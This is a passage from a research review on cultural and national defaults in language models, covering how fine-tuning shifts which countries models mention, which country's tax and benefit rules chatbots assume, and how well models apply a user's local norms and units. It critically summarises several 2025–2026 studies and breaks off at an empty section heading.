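Tuned models named more places but concentrated more heavily on a few of them. Evenness fell in seven of the eight pairs and rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B.

The paper concludes that tuning sharply increases references to both Japan and the United States in every model family. Its counts support this only for Japan, mentions of which rose in all eight pairs of base and tuned models. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three from Alibaba's Qwen family. The base models left far more questions unanswered than the tuned ones, which lowers their counts for every country. If there were about 1,300 questions per language, as the paper's percentages imply, the United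 States appeared in a little over a quarter of the usable answers both before and after tuning.

To find out when the concentration grows, the researchers used OLMo, a family of open models whose developer also publishes versions from partway through training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Further training then produces the final version.

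| Model | Japan: base → fine-tuned → final | United States: base → fine-tuned → final | Evenness: base → fine-tuned → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 → 130 → 163 | 97 → 520 → 566 | 0.84 → 0.63 → 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 → 361 → 221 | 216 → 390 → 368 | 0.77 → 0.65 → 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 → 395 → 478 | 186 → 212 → 171 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 → 453 → 386 | 186 → 213 → 289 | 0.74 → 0.66 → 0.68 |

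Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training had smaller effects that differed between models. The country that gained was mainly the United States in OLMo 2 7B and mainly Japan in the OLMo 3 models.

The base models had received a different prompt, with solved examples, so the researchers also gave that prompt to three of the tuned OLMo models. The tuned models' answers changed somewhat, but Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the concentration.

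The fine-tuning data may contain too little about other countries. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to identify texts with cultural content, such as references to local food, holidays or customs. They found such content in 65% of a sample of web pages used to train base models, but in only 12% of the requests in a fine-tuning set for OLMo. A large part of that set was mathematics.

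The real drop in cultural content between web pages and fine-tuning examples is probably smaller than Sahu and colleagues measured. They labelled whole web pages but only the user's side of the fine-tuning examples, and a longer text has more chances to mention a holiday or a dish. They also took equal numbers of pages from every language except English, so small languages make up a larger share of their sample than of actual training text. A shortage of cultural content also wouldn't explain why the remaining answers favour Japan or the United States.

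Fine-tuning data favour American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined 21 public datasets for the later stages of training and counted words that differ between American and British English. The American form appeared in 76% of cases. All six collections of text for training base models also favoured American forms, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning introduces the preference. American spelling is also weak evidence of whose laws or customs a text describes.

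The effect of tuning seems to depend on who developed the model, rather than simply making every model more American. In the Chinese-developed Qwen models, tuning raised mentions of China from 32 to 310 in the smallest model, from 35 to 140 in the middle one and from 67 to 192 in the largest. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar pattern in political judgments. They gave seven pairs of base and tuned models from American, French and Chinese developers descriptions of conflicts between two countries, and made the models choose which country had acted more justifiably.

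Most of the base models were close to neutral on China. After tuning, three of the four Chinese models became more favourable to China and all three Western models became less so. Qwen 2.5 changed by far the most, going from near neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

With only seven pairs, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight. A neutral score doesn't prove that a base model has no preference, because the preference may show only after the model has learned to answer questions. But Qwen's base model answered in the required format almost every time, so its change is unlikely to be a formatting problem.

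*Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that the effect of tuning depends on the model. It tested whether models favor a cultural norm or the user's preference when the two conflict. After tuning, Llama and Qwen gave more weight to the user's preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral gave more weight to the norm.

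## Which country's rules chatbots assume in questions about tax, work and benefits

A chatbot can answer a tax question using the wrong country's rules without the reader noticing. CanadianSME's trade report *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season* describes a business owner who hadn't realised that a chatbot's tax plan relied on US rules. The report's source is a company that sells bookkeeping software, so it can't be used to judge how common this is. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) similarly warns judges in England and Wales that chatbots often rely heavily on American and historic law.

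Wang and Suresh measured how often models assume a country in questions like these. They chose 60 topics from collections of legal questions and international standards on rights, work and government. They turned each topic into a short phrase without the names of countries, laws or agencies, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" or "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher wrote every phrase in English and Chinese.

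Four of the seven models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no system prompt (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message), with a system prompt telling it to answer "directly and concisely", and with one telling it to "give only one answer". This makes 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses.

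These invented responses to the prompt about unemployment insurance show how the study's labels apply.

| Label | Response |
|---|---|
| US | State agencies pay benefits, usually for up to 26 weeks, under federal guidelines |
| China | Under the Social Insurance Law, benefits last for up to 24 months |
| Other | You claim Jobseeker's Allowance from the Department for Work and Pensions |
| Multiple | Benefits last for up to 26 weeks in most US states and up to 24 months in China |
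| Generic | It replaces part of a worker's wage for a limited time after a job loss |

A second person relabelled 150 responses and chose the original label for 125 of them. That is enough agreement to support the large differences in this study, but not differences of a few points.

### English and Chinese defaults

Combining the results for all seven models gives these shares.

| Rules in the response | English, no system prompt | English, single answer | Chinese, no system prompt | Chinese, single answer |
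|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another country or the EU | 1.2% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Multiple | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

With no system prompt, more than 70% of the English responses compared countries or answered in general terms. The models were twice as likely to assume China when asked in Chinese as to assume the United States when asked in English. A Chinese speaker living in Germany may therefore be more likely than an English speaker there to get the wrong country's rules.

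Chatbots rarely assume US rules when asked in Chinese. LocQA did find too many American answers in languages other than English, but it also counted replies that gave the American answer alongside others.

Telling models to be direct and concise made little difference to how often they assumed US rules. In English, the share of responses that did so rose from 23.6% to 25.2%, and general answers replaced many of the comparisons.

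### Why the developer's country matters less

Averaged over the three conditions, American and Chinese models made similar assumptions when the prompt was in the same language.

| Prompt and rules | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt, US rules | 43% | 39% |
| Chinese prompt, US rules | 1% | 3% |
| English prompt, China's rules | Under 1% | 3% |
| Chinese prompt, China's rules | 49% | 51% |

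Switching from English to Chinese nearly eliminated the use of US rules in both groups, and all seven models changed in the same direction in every condition. Models differed more within groups than between them. GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its English responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

The developer's country made more difference when there was no system prompt. Asked in Chinese without one, the Chinese models assumed China in 62% of responses and the American models in 43%. But when told to give a single answer, the American models assumed China more often than the Chinese models did, in 59% of responses compared with 46%. The models did not consistently favor their developer's country in these results.

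Wang and Suresh suggest that the models learned these associations from their training text. English pages about income tax often mention American agencies, and Chinese pages often mention mainland Chinese ones. Since developers in both countries train on large amounts of text in both languages, their models would learn similar associations. This is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of training text from the effects of human feedback or of hidden instructions from the companies that run the models.

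Some of the apparent effect of language may also come from clues to the country in the prompts' wording. The English prompts use the American spelling "labor" and the mostly American word "antitrust". The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the one about administrative appeals uses a term from the title of a mainland statute.

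### What the single-answer condition measures

The 74.5% figure shows which country models favour when they have to pick one, not how often people get American rules in ordinary use. Few people tell a chatbot to give only one answer, although a company might put a similar instruction in its system prompt to keep replies short.

The instruction also had a much larger effect in English than in Chinese. In English, the share of responses that relied on a single country's rules rose from 28% to 91%. In Chinese, it rose only from 52% to 57%, and it fell for the Chinese models. Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure to commit makes models settle on one country, but this holds mainly for English.

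Even in English, 16% of the single answers used the rules of somewhere other than the United States or China. This may be because some topics have a more obvious example elsewhere. The United States has no value-added tax, for instance, and the best-known law on personal data is the European Union's. Wang and Suresh don't break the results down by topic, so this explanation is a guess.

The condition with no system prompt is closer to ordinary use, but people rarely type noun phrases like "Tax filing and payment procedures". A real question may mention a currency or a benefit that reveals the country. It may also ask about "my" tax return, which makes a general answer less useful and might push a model to pick a country. These effects work in opposite directions, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 23.6%.

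Consumer apps may also have access to the user's location. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells software for hiding one's location, asked chatbots about tax through a server in Australia. ChatGPT used phrases such as "If you're in Australia", Gemini covered Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Grok focused on US tax returns. This is a single simulated conversation, but it shows that audit results may not carry over to an app. Wang and Suresh ran the models themselves or used companies' interfaces for programmers, so the models probably had no information about the user's location.

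An app might also work out the user's country from earlier conversations. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as one for a reliable mobile carrier, where an old chat on another subject reveals where the user lives. For the 895 requests that depended on age, location, religion or culture, the best of five memory systems had a relevant chat among its top five results about 3% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose old chats that had little in common with the request, so this is close to a worst case.

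English and Chinese are also unusual in that one large country dominates the online text in each. Spanish and Arabic are spread over many countries, so the results may not extend to them. The study did not include users, so it doesn't show how many people would notice the wrong country's rules or act on them.

Finally, the labels don't distinguish stated assumptions from unstated ones. A response that begins "In the United States" is labeled US, and so is one that cites the IRS without saying that it assumes the user is in the US. No label covers responses that ask which country the user means.

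### WildSEEK's rule for American defaults

*WildSEEK* distinguishes hidden assumptions from open ones. It contains 3,077 English queries that people sent to chatbots between 2023 and 2025, on subjects including money, health, law and personal safety. An LLM judge decides whether each response is free of American defaults.

The judge first looks in the query for a clue to the country. A US state or Medicare indicates the United States, and the NHS or Universal Credit indicates Britain. Without a clue, a response fails if it treats American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as universal, for example by saying that bank deposits are insured up to $250,000, the American limit.

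American content is acceptable if the response labels it clearly or prompts the user to check local rules. Universal content, such as mathematics or basic biology, is also acceptable.

When asked "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?", the model listed the IRS, the US Army Corps of Engineers and the US government's jobs website without saying that they were American. The user may well have been American, since "appraisal trainee" sounds like a term from American licensing. A response fails under this rule if it doesn't state which country it assumes, even if it assumes the right one.

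The table gives the share of responses that failed. Analytical queries ask for advice, comparison or judgment, and factual ones can be answered from a single source.

| Model | Factual, no search | Analytical, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 13.4% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 21.0% | 20.6% |
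| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 10.2% | – | – |

These rates are lower than the 23.6% in the audit partly because many of the queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have little to do with any country's rules. The rates therefore don't measure how often models assume the United States when the country matters. GPT-5.4 assumed US rules least often among the American models in both studies, which suggests that developers can reduce this tendency.

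Web search made the problem worse for Claude and GPT-5.4. The paper reports no significant effect for these two models, but it tested only for a decrease, so it couldn't have detected the doubling of Claude's rate. This might happen if search returns mostly American pages and the model summarises them without adding which country they apply to.

The exact rates are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as an American default. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, two annotators' agreement on this criterion was only 0.28, rising to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. Their agreement over all criteria was 0.79 after discussion. The judge matched the final human label in 83% of only 31 cases. This measure is good enough to distinguish 3% from 21%, but not 9% from 11%.

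### Asking, stating the assumption or comparing countries

Suppose someone asks, "How long can I claim unemployment benefit?" A chatbot that doesn't know the country could reply in several ways.

| Approach | Reply | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Which country are you in? | An extra message before any answer |
| State the assumption | In most US states, up to 26 weeks. If you live elsewhere, tell me where. | An extra message only if the guess is wrong |
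| Compare | Up to 26 weeks in most US states and up to 24 months in China. | Reading about other countries, perhaps without finding one's own |

Comparing countries' rules suits someone who wants an overview, but it's a poor way to help one person with a claim. A comparison of the United States and China doesn't help a user in Germany, and a comparison of every country would be too long to read.

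The choice between asking and guessing depends on the stakes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question is worth asking if its answer improves the result by more than the question costs. For a missing country, this means asking when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking.

Suppose a chatbot guesses the user's country correctly 80% of the time, and the user would take ten seconds to answer if it asked. If a wrong date for a public holiday takes 30 seconds to correct, guessing wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds on average, so the chatbot should guess. If a wrong tax rule takes two hours to correct, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, so it should ask.

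A wrong guess does less harm when the chatbot states its assumption, because a user who notices the words "in most US states" can correct it immediately. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its written rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. It tells them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and usually to attempt an answer. It may be better to handle minor points as assumptions that the user can correct.

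Models have rarely asked for missing details such as the country. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous questions did not specify a country, such as one about when a television series starts. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of them when asked for an answer.

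These figures probably overstate the gap between how often models recognise an ambiguous question and how often they ask for clarification. Many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The researchers had also told the models to answer directly, which discourages them from asking. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

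Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards confident answers over clarifying questions. People who rate answers without knowing the user's country would have little reason to mark down one that assumes American rules. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that giving evaluators details about the user could reverse the ranking of two models. Their results also suggested that models' default answers lean towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) contexts.

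Newer systems that search the web and write long reports have the same weakness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) removed details such as place, period or population from research questions and gave the questions to three such systems. The reports met the original need less well, although their citations were about as accurate as before. The systems usually didn't detect the missing details, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued.

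Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those without one in three of four comparisons. This may be because the systems noticed the gap mainly when it was serious, rather than because stating assumptions does harm. The scores also measured only how well a report met the original need, not how easily a reader could spot a wrong guess.

Users may also check answers less carefully when the assistant asks them questions first. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a car. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, and few found the questions a burden. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the responses that contained a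 planted mistake, compared with 39%.

People accepted 60% of the responses with a mistake on a point the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Similarly, a user who has told a chatbot that she lives in Canada may stop checking whether the rules in its answer are Canadian.

For questions about tax or benefits, a chatbot should ask which country the question is about, then name the country and the law in its answer so the user can check them. For simpler questions, it is probably enough to answer for the most likely country and name it in the first sentence. Wang and Suresh recommend much the same, but they didn't test whether this helps users catch mistakes.

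## Whether models apply a country's norms when they give advice

A chatbot may know which country a user lives in and still ignore that country's norms when it gives advice. Suppose a woman in Lagos writes that her husband and both their families want her to give up her career. A model might correctly estimate what most Nigerians think about working wives, yet give her the same advice it would give a woman in Boston. A quiz about Nigerian norms can't detect this, because each question specifies which norm is relevant. In *SafeWorld*, GPT-4-turbo left out about half of the relevant norms and laws even when the prompt listed them, so knowing a norm and using it need separate tests.

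### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026) audits the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to leave her job, and both families support him. She writes, "I do not want to give up my career", and asks what to do. Other dilemmas involve an arranged marriage, therapy that the family considers shameful, and a manager who is making a mistake.

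For nine countries, each model received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, the only version was in English without such a sentence. This produced 840 responses. They are in nine languages according to the paper's list, but seven according to its abstract.

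Two LLM judges scored each response from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), with 3 as balanced. The researcher then subtracted the country's World Values Survey score, converted to the same range. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the survey. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

| User's country | Average score of the advice | Survey score | Gap |
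|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

(Nigeria's survey score differs from the 1.94 given earlier because some survey questions apply to several dilemmas and count more than once here.)

The audit concludes that all three models give Western-style advice to people from societies that put family and community first. It attributes the reversal for Japan to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. Both conclusions depend on the survey scores, most of which seem to measure something else.

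### What the survey asked

The audit matches each dilemma to one of five survey questions, which it identifies by number. According to the question list in the World Values Survey (2023), only one of the five numbers belongs to a question on the subject given in the audit.

| Question | Subject according to the audit | Subject according to the survey | Dilemmas matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree the parents chose, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
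| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | The wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | The eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | The importance of religion | Therapy, missing a religious event |

The audit gives Japan 5.00 and the United States 2.10 on "divorce", which would make Americans far less accepting of divorce than the Japanese. These figures make more sense for the question about authority, so the problem doesn't look like a misprint in the question numbers. In the World Values Survey, 81% of Japanese respondents said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, compared with 12% of American respondents.

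The conversion to a 1–5 scale also seems to have gone wrong. The audit gives Mexico 5.00 on Q71 and explains that such a score means the national average is at the very end of the answer scale. That would require every Mexican respondent to have no confidence at all in the government. In the World Values Survey, 54% said they had none, and the average converts to about 4.1. The audit seems to have set the ends of its scale at the lowest- and highest-scoring countries, which would make each country's score depend on which others are in the comparison.

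Even with the right questions, subtracting one score from the other would be doubtful. A judge's 4 for "keep your job" and a survey's 4 for attitudes to working women are not in the same unit, so the size of the difference between them has no clear meaning. Subtraction would also give a model its largest gap in the country with the lowest survey score, even if its advice were identical everywhere.

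It still makes sense to compare advice with something outside the model, because the judges' scores alone can't show that advice is too individualist for anyone. A safer comparison would test only whether countries with more individualist survey answers get more individualist advice. The audit found correlations of 0.37 to 0.42 between the two, but with only ten countries these could easily be due to chance. They are also hard to interpret because most of the survey questions were the wrong ones.

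The judges scored advice to Indian users as almost exactly balanced between individualist and collectivist, while advice to German users averaged 4.22, so the models did adjust. Advice to Japanese users was about as individualist as advice to Mexican users (3.69) and Chinese users (3.65). The reversal for Japan therefore comes from its high survey score, not from unusually collectivist advice. The test used English as the local language for Nigeria, so a third of the prompts gave no clue that the user was Nigerian.

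The advice leaned towards individual choice in eight of the nine countries, but the dilemmas encourage this because most come from someone who already wants the individualist option. In one, a person whose family opposes therapy has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended treatment. Advice to see the therapist may reflect the user's wishes and the doctor's recommendation rather than Western values.

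### Should advice follow the majority?

One argument for following local values is that the user has to live with the consequences of the advice. Where people rely on relatives for childcare, housing and care in old age, a break with the family can do far more harm than it would in a country with generous public services. Advice that ignores this is poor even for someone who wants to put her career first. Also, when a user's country is the only information available about her, the majority view there is a reasonable first guess at her own.

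The audit also raises the concern that if a few models give the same kind of advice to hundreds of millions of people, they could gradually push different societies towards one set of values. This is plausible, but the audit didn't study whether anyone acted on the advice.

On the other hand, people who ask for advice about a family conflict are unlikely to be typical of their country, since someone who is happy to accept an arranged marriage has no reason to ask for advice about it. National averages are a weak guide to individuals in any case, as the European survey data showed. Majorities can also support things that harm the person asking. For example, a widespread belief that therapy is shameful isn't a reason to go without treatment.

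Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) warn in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* that adapting responses to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes, trap people in echo chambers and misjudge those who belong to two cultures.

These arguments conflict less if the model treats a norm as a fact about the user's situation rather than as an instruction about what to recommend. Good advice to the woman in Lagos would be frank about what she might lose by refusing, and might suggest a relative who could mediate. It wouldn't tell her to give in just because most of her neighbours would. This advice could score a 4 on the audit's scale, the same as advice that never mentions her family's likely reaction.

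A better test would be to ask people in each country, ideally some who have faced a similar problem, which advice they would find useful. The audit acknowledges that it didn't measure what users want.

### Recognising the country without using it

Miao and colleagues avoided the dispute about values by testing units of measurement, which have a correct answer in each country. Their dataset, CAPRI, consists of simulated conversations, each about a picture. In one, a user who has given the name Antoine and a French phone number asks for the temperature on a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The model should answer in Celsius, or in Fahrenheit if the user gives the name James and an American number.

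The researchers tested inference and response separately. In one task, the model read the conversation and named the user's country. In the other, it answered the question about the picture and was scored only on the unit it used. The prompt for the second task told the model to suit its answer to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell it to work out the country first.

With no clues, models almost never named the right country, but 30% to 60% of their answers used the right unit. With one clue, they named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two, almost always. The share of answers in the right unit rose much more slowly and was still lower with two clues. When the user stated the country, this gap narrowed for every model family except Llama. It nearly closed in the larger models when they were prompted to infer the country before answering, so these models had the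 necessary knowledge but often didn't apply it.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most of the ten countries use the metric system and a model can often get the unit right without considering the user. A model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of these conversations, while one that named a country at random would be right in 10%. Models still got units wrong even when they could identify the country almost every time, which is better evidence of a gap.

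Annotators who had lived in the user's country also made mistakes, choosing the right unit in 91% of conversations. The researchers mixed in conversations with American users as a check, and the annotators got only 75% of those right.

A model's guess about the user's country didn't determine which units it used. Without any clues, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, yet the models mostly answered in metric units. The exception was prices, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave in dollars, and the other models did much the same. A model that defaults to the US on one subject therefore may not do so on another.

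Miao and colleagues also asked about expressions whose meaning varies between cultures, such as "evening". More clues led to more varied answers, but the variation wasn't always adaptation to a culture. A single clue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. A test that counts any change as cultural sensitivity would count these changes too.

### General norms and hidden stereotypes

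Social norms are harder to test than units because a model can be right about a norm by being vague. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and human annotators the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. Both wrote rules that the stories suggested, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while married". Other people from each country then rated the rules.

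Raters gave GPT-4o's rules an average accuracy of at least 3.8 out of 5 in every country. The rules were as accurate as the human-written ones for India and Iran, and 0.2 points less accurate for China. But the raters found them less specific to the culture, so part of their accuracy came from stating norms that people almost anywhere would accept. Telling the model to write as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already made the setting clear.

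The researchers next asked GPT-4o to rate 20 rules from each of the four countries, first with no country named and then as a person from each country. Its default ratings were closest to its American ones, with an average divergence of 0.12 (0 means identical), and furthest from its Chinese ones, at 0.33. As with the default ratings of everyday norms, this compares the model's ratings only with each other, not with those of real Americans or Chinese people.

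GPT-4o's own rules were less stereotypical than the human ones, but stereotypes appeared when it rated rules as a person from a named country. Answering as a Chinese person, it mostly disagreed with "It is bad to work all of the time", while Chinese annotators moderately agreed. Answering as an Iranian, it strongly agreed that young bachelors shouldn't live alone, while Iranian annotators were divided.

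These examples come from a set that the researchers chose for being stereotypical, so they don't show how often this happens. The human comparison is also weak because each rule had only five raters, many of them living in English-speaking countries. Still, making advice more local helps only if the model's picture of the place is accurate, and a model with this picture of China might tell an exhausted worker in Chengdu that long hours are simply expected there.

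### Learning norms from repeated encounters

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether models can learn a country's norms from people's reactions, as newcomers learn many of them. The paper introduces 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, a small "learner" model tries to get something from a local person, played by Google's larger Gemma 4 31B. Nobody tells the learner the relevant norm, but the local person should grant the request only if the learner follows it.

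After each conversation, the larger model scored the learner's behaviour −1 for breaking the norm, 0 for partly following it or +1 for following it. In the most successful setup, the learner read the conversation and its score, wrote down the norms it had inferred and used these notes in later encounters.

The best learner, Gemma 4 E4B, averaged 0.13 without notes. With notes, it averaged 0.19 in its first round of scenarios and 0.34 in the next two. Qwen3-8B rose from −0.17 in the first round to 0.01 afterwards. The later rounds repeated the same scenarios, so some of this improvement came from remembering particular situations. In new scenarios, notes raised Gemma's score by only 0.12 points and Qwen's by only 0.06 over having no notes.

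One experiment used invented norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of elders. It gives better evidence of learning because the models couldn't have learned these norms from their training text. Notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03, but the experiment had only 15 scenarios, and the model still broke the norms about as often as it followed them.

Models that inferred a norm didn't always follow it. The two Gemma learners wrote notes that were about equally similar to the true norms, but the larger one scored 0.34 with its notes and the smaller one 0.16. The two Qwen learners' notes were also about equally similar, but the smaller model scored slightly higher. Most models' notes were closer to the true norms for China than for New Zealand, yet every model scored higher for New Zealand. The models may need to infer less there because they already behave in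 ways that suit New Zealanders. The similarity measure is crude because it compares the general meaning of texts and could miss an important detail.

The local people were also simulated, and one model, Gemma, played them and judged the learners. Human checkers accepted 92% of its judgments in a sample of 60, which suggests that it usually applied the written norms correctly. But a learner could still be adapting to Gemma's simulation of a Japanese host rather than to a real one. Real users also don't score a chatbot's manners after every conversation, so it would have much less feedback to learn from.

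## What changes when the prompt names a country, the language changes or the model is retrained

The simplest way to get more local answers is to name the country in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its answers on the cultural map moved closer to most countries' survey results but further from Finland's and Switzerland's. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models and checked whether software could write a better prompt than a person.

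Their hand-written prompt began "You are a citizen of", followed by the country. To find an alternative, they had a language model generate many instructions. An optimisation program tried these on the map's ten questions and kept the one whose answers were closest to the surveys on average. The researchers tuned the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the groups so that every country was in the test group once.

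| Model | Average distance, no country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt, test countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The hand-written prompt helped all five models. The optimised prompt did better still for four of them, but worse for Llama 3.3. These results come from the best of four set-ups, so they slightly overstate how well the method works. When a much smaller model proposed the instructions, the same optimiser's prompts did worse than the hand-written one on three models and about the same on a fourth.

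The test used countries that were new to the optimiser but the same ten questions. When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were on the self-expression side of the map. An instruction that simply made answers more conservative would therefore help with most countries, including new ones. Testing the instruction on other survey questions would show whether it does more than that.

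### Which countries gain

With the optimised prompt, GPT-OSS 120B's answers moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan's position on the map, but only 0.14 units closer to that of the United States. Both figures include results from the tuning countries. Many African, Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries also had large gains. A country's gain can't be larger than its starting distance, so countries near a model's default have little to gain.

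*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found a similar pattern in newer models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 countries. The researchers compared three ways of naming a country: "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" and "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" They wrote each prompt in a language the survey had used in that country, and also tested prompts in the local language that didn't name the country.

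The table shows how much closer to the survey each prompt brought the answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Estimate that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
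| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the larger gains are modest. GPT-5.4's average gap from the survey fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, when it estimated another person's answer. No prompt could have closed the gap completely, because the models had to choose one option while survey respondents disagree with each other.

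When the models estimated another person's answer, Jordan gained most for every model except Claude. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also did consistently well. GPT-5.4 gained little for the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) or Great Britain (0.010). Qwen's answers moved away from the surveys for all three countries, with about 40% getting worse and only a quarter improving. A small starting gap could explain GPT-5.4's small gains, but not Qwen's losses. Qwen seems to have changed answers that didn't need changing, as GPT-4o did for Finland.

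The models adjusted best on religion, where differences between countries are large and well known. They did worst on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

### Does the local language help?

A user who writes in Korean gives a model a clue to the country without naming it. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had eight models give the percentage of people who would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions. The study covered ten countries, each surveyed in a single language. Switching from English to that language brought the models' answers closer to those of the country's respondents in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

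That figure counts how often the answers improved but doesn't measure how much they improved. These are the scores for four of the countries, averaged over the eight models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, as a person from there | Local language, as a person from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
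| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |

Changing the prompt's language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more than either alone. Switching to Spanish helped less, perhaps because the models' answers reflected an average of views across the Spanish-speaking world rather than views in Chile or Uruguay.

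In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of 23 World Values Survey questions, they checked whether the models' answers varied between 11 countries in the same way as people's answers. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also asked for the perspective of someone from the country, and 0.44 when it asked for that perspective in English. On Hofstede's six dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53.

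### Why the studies disagree

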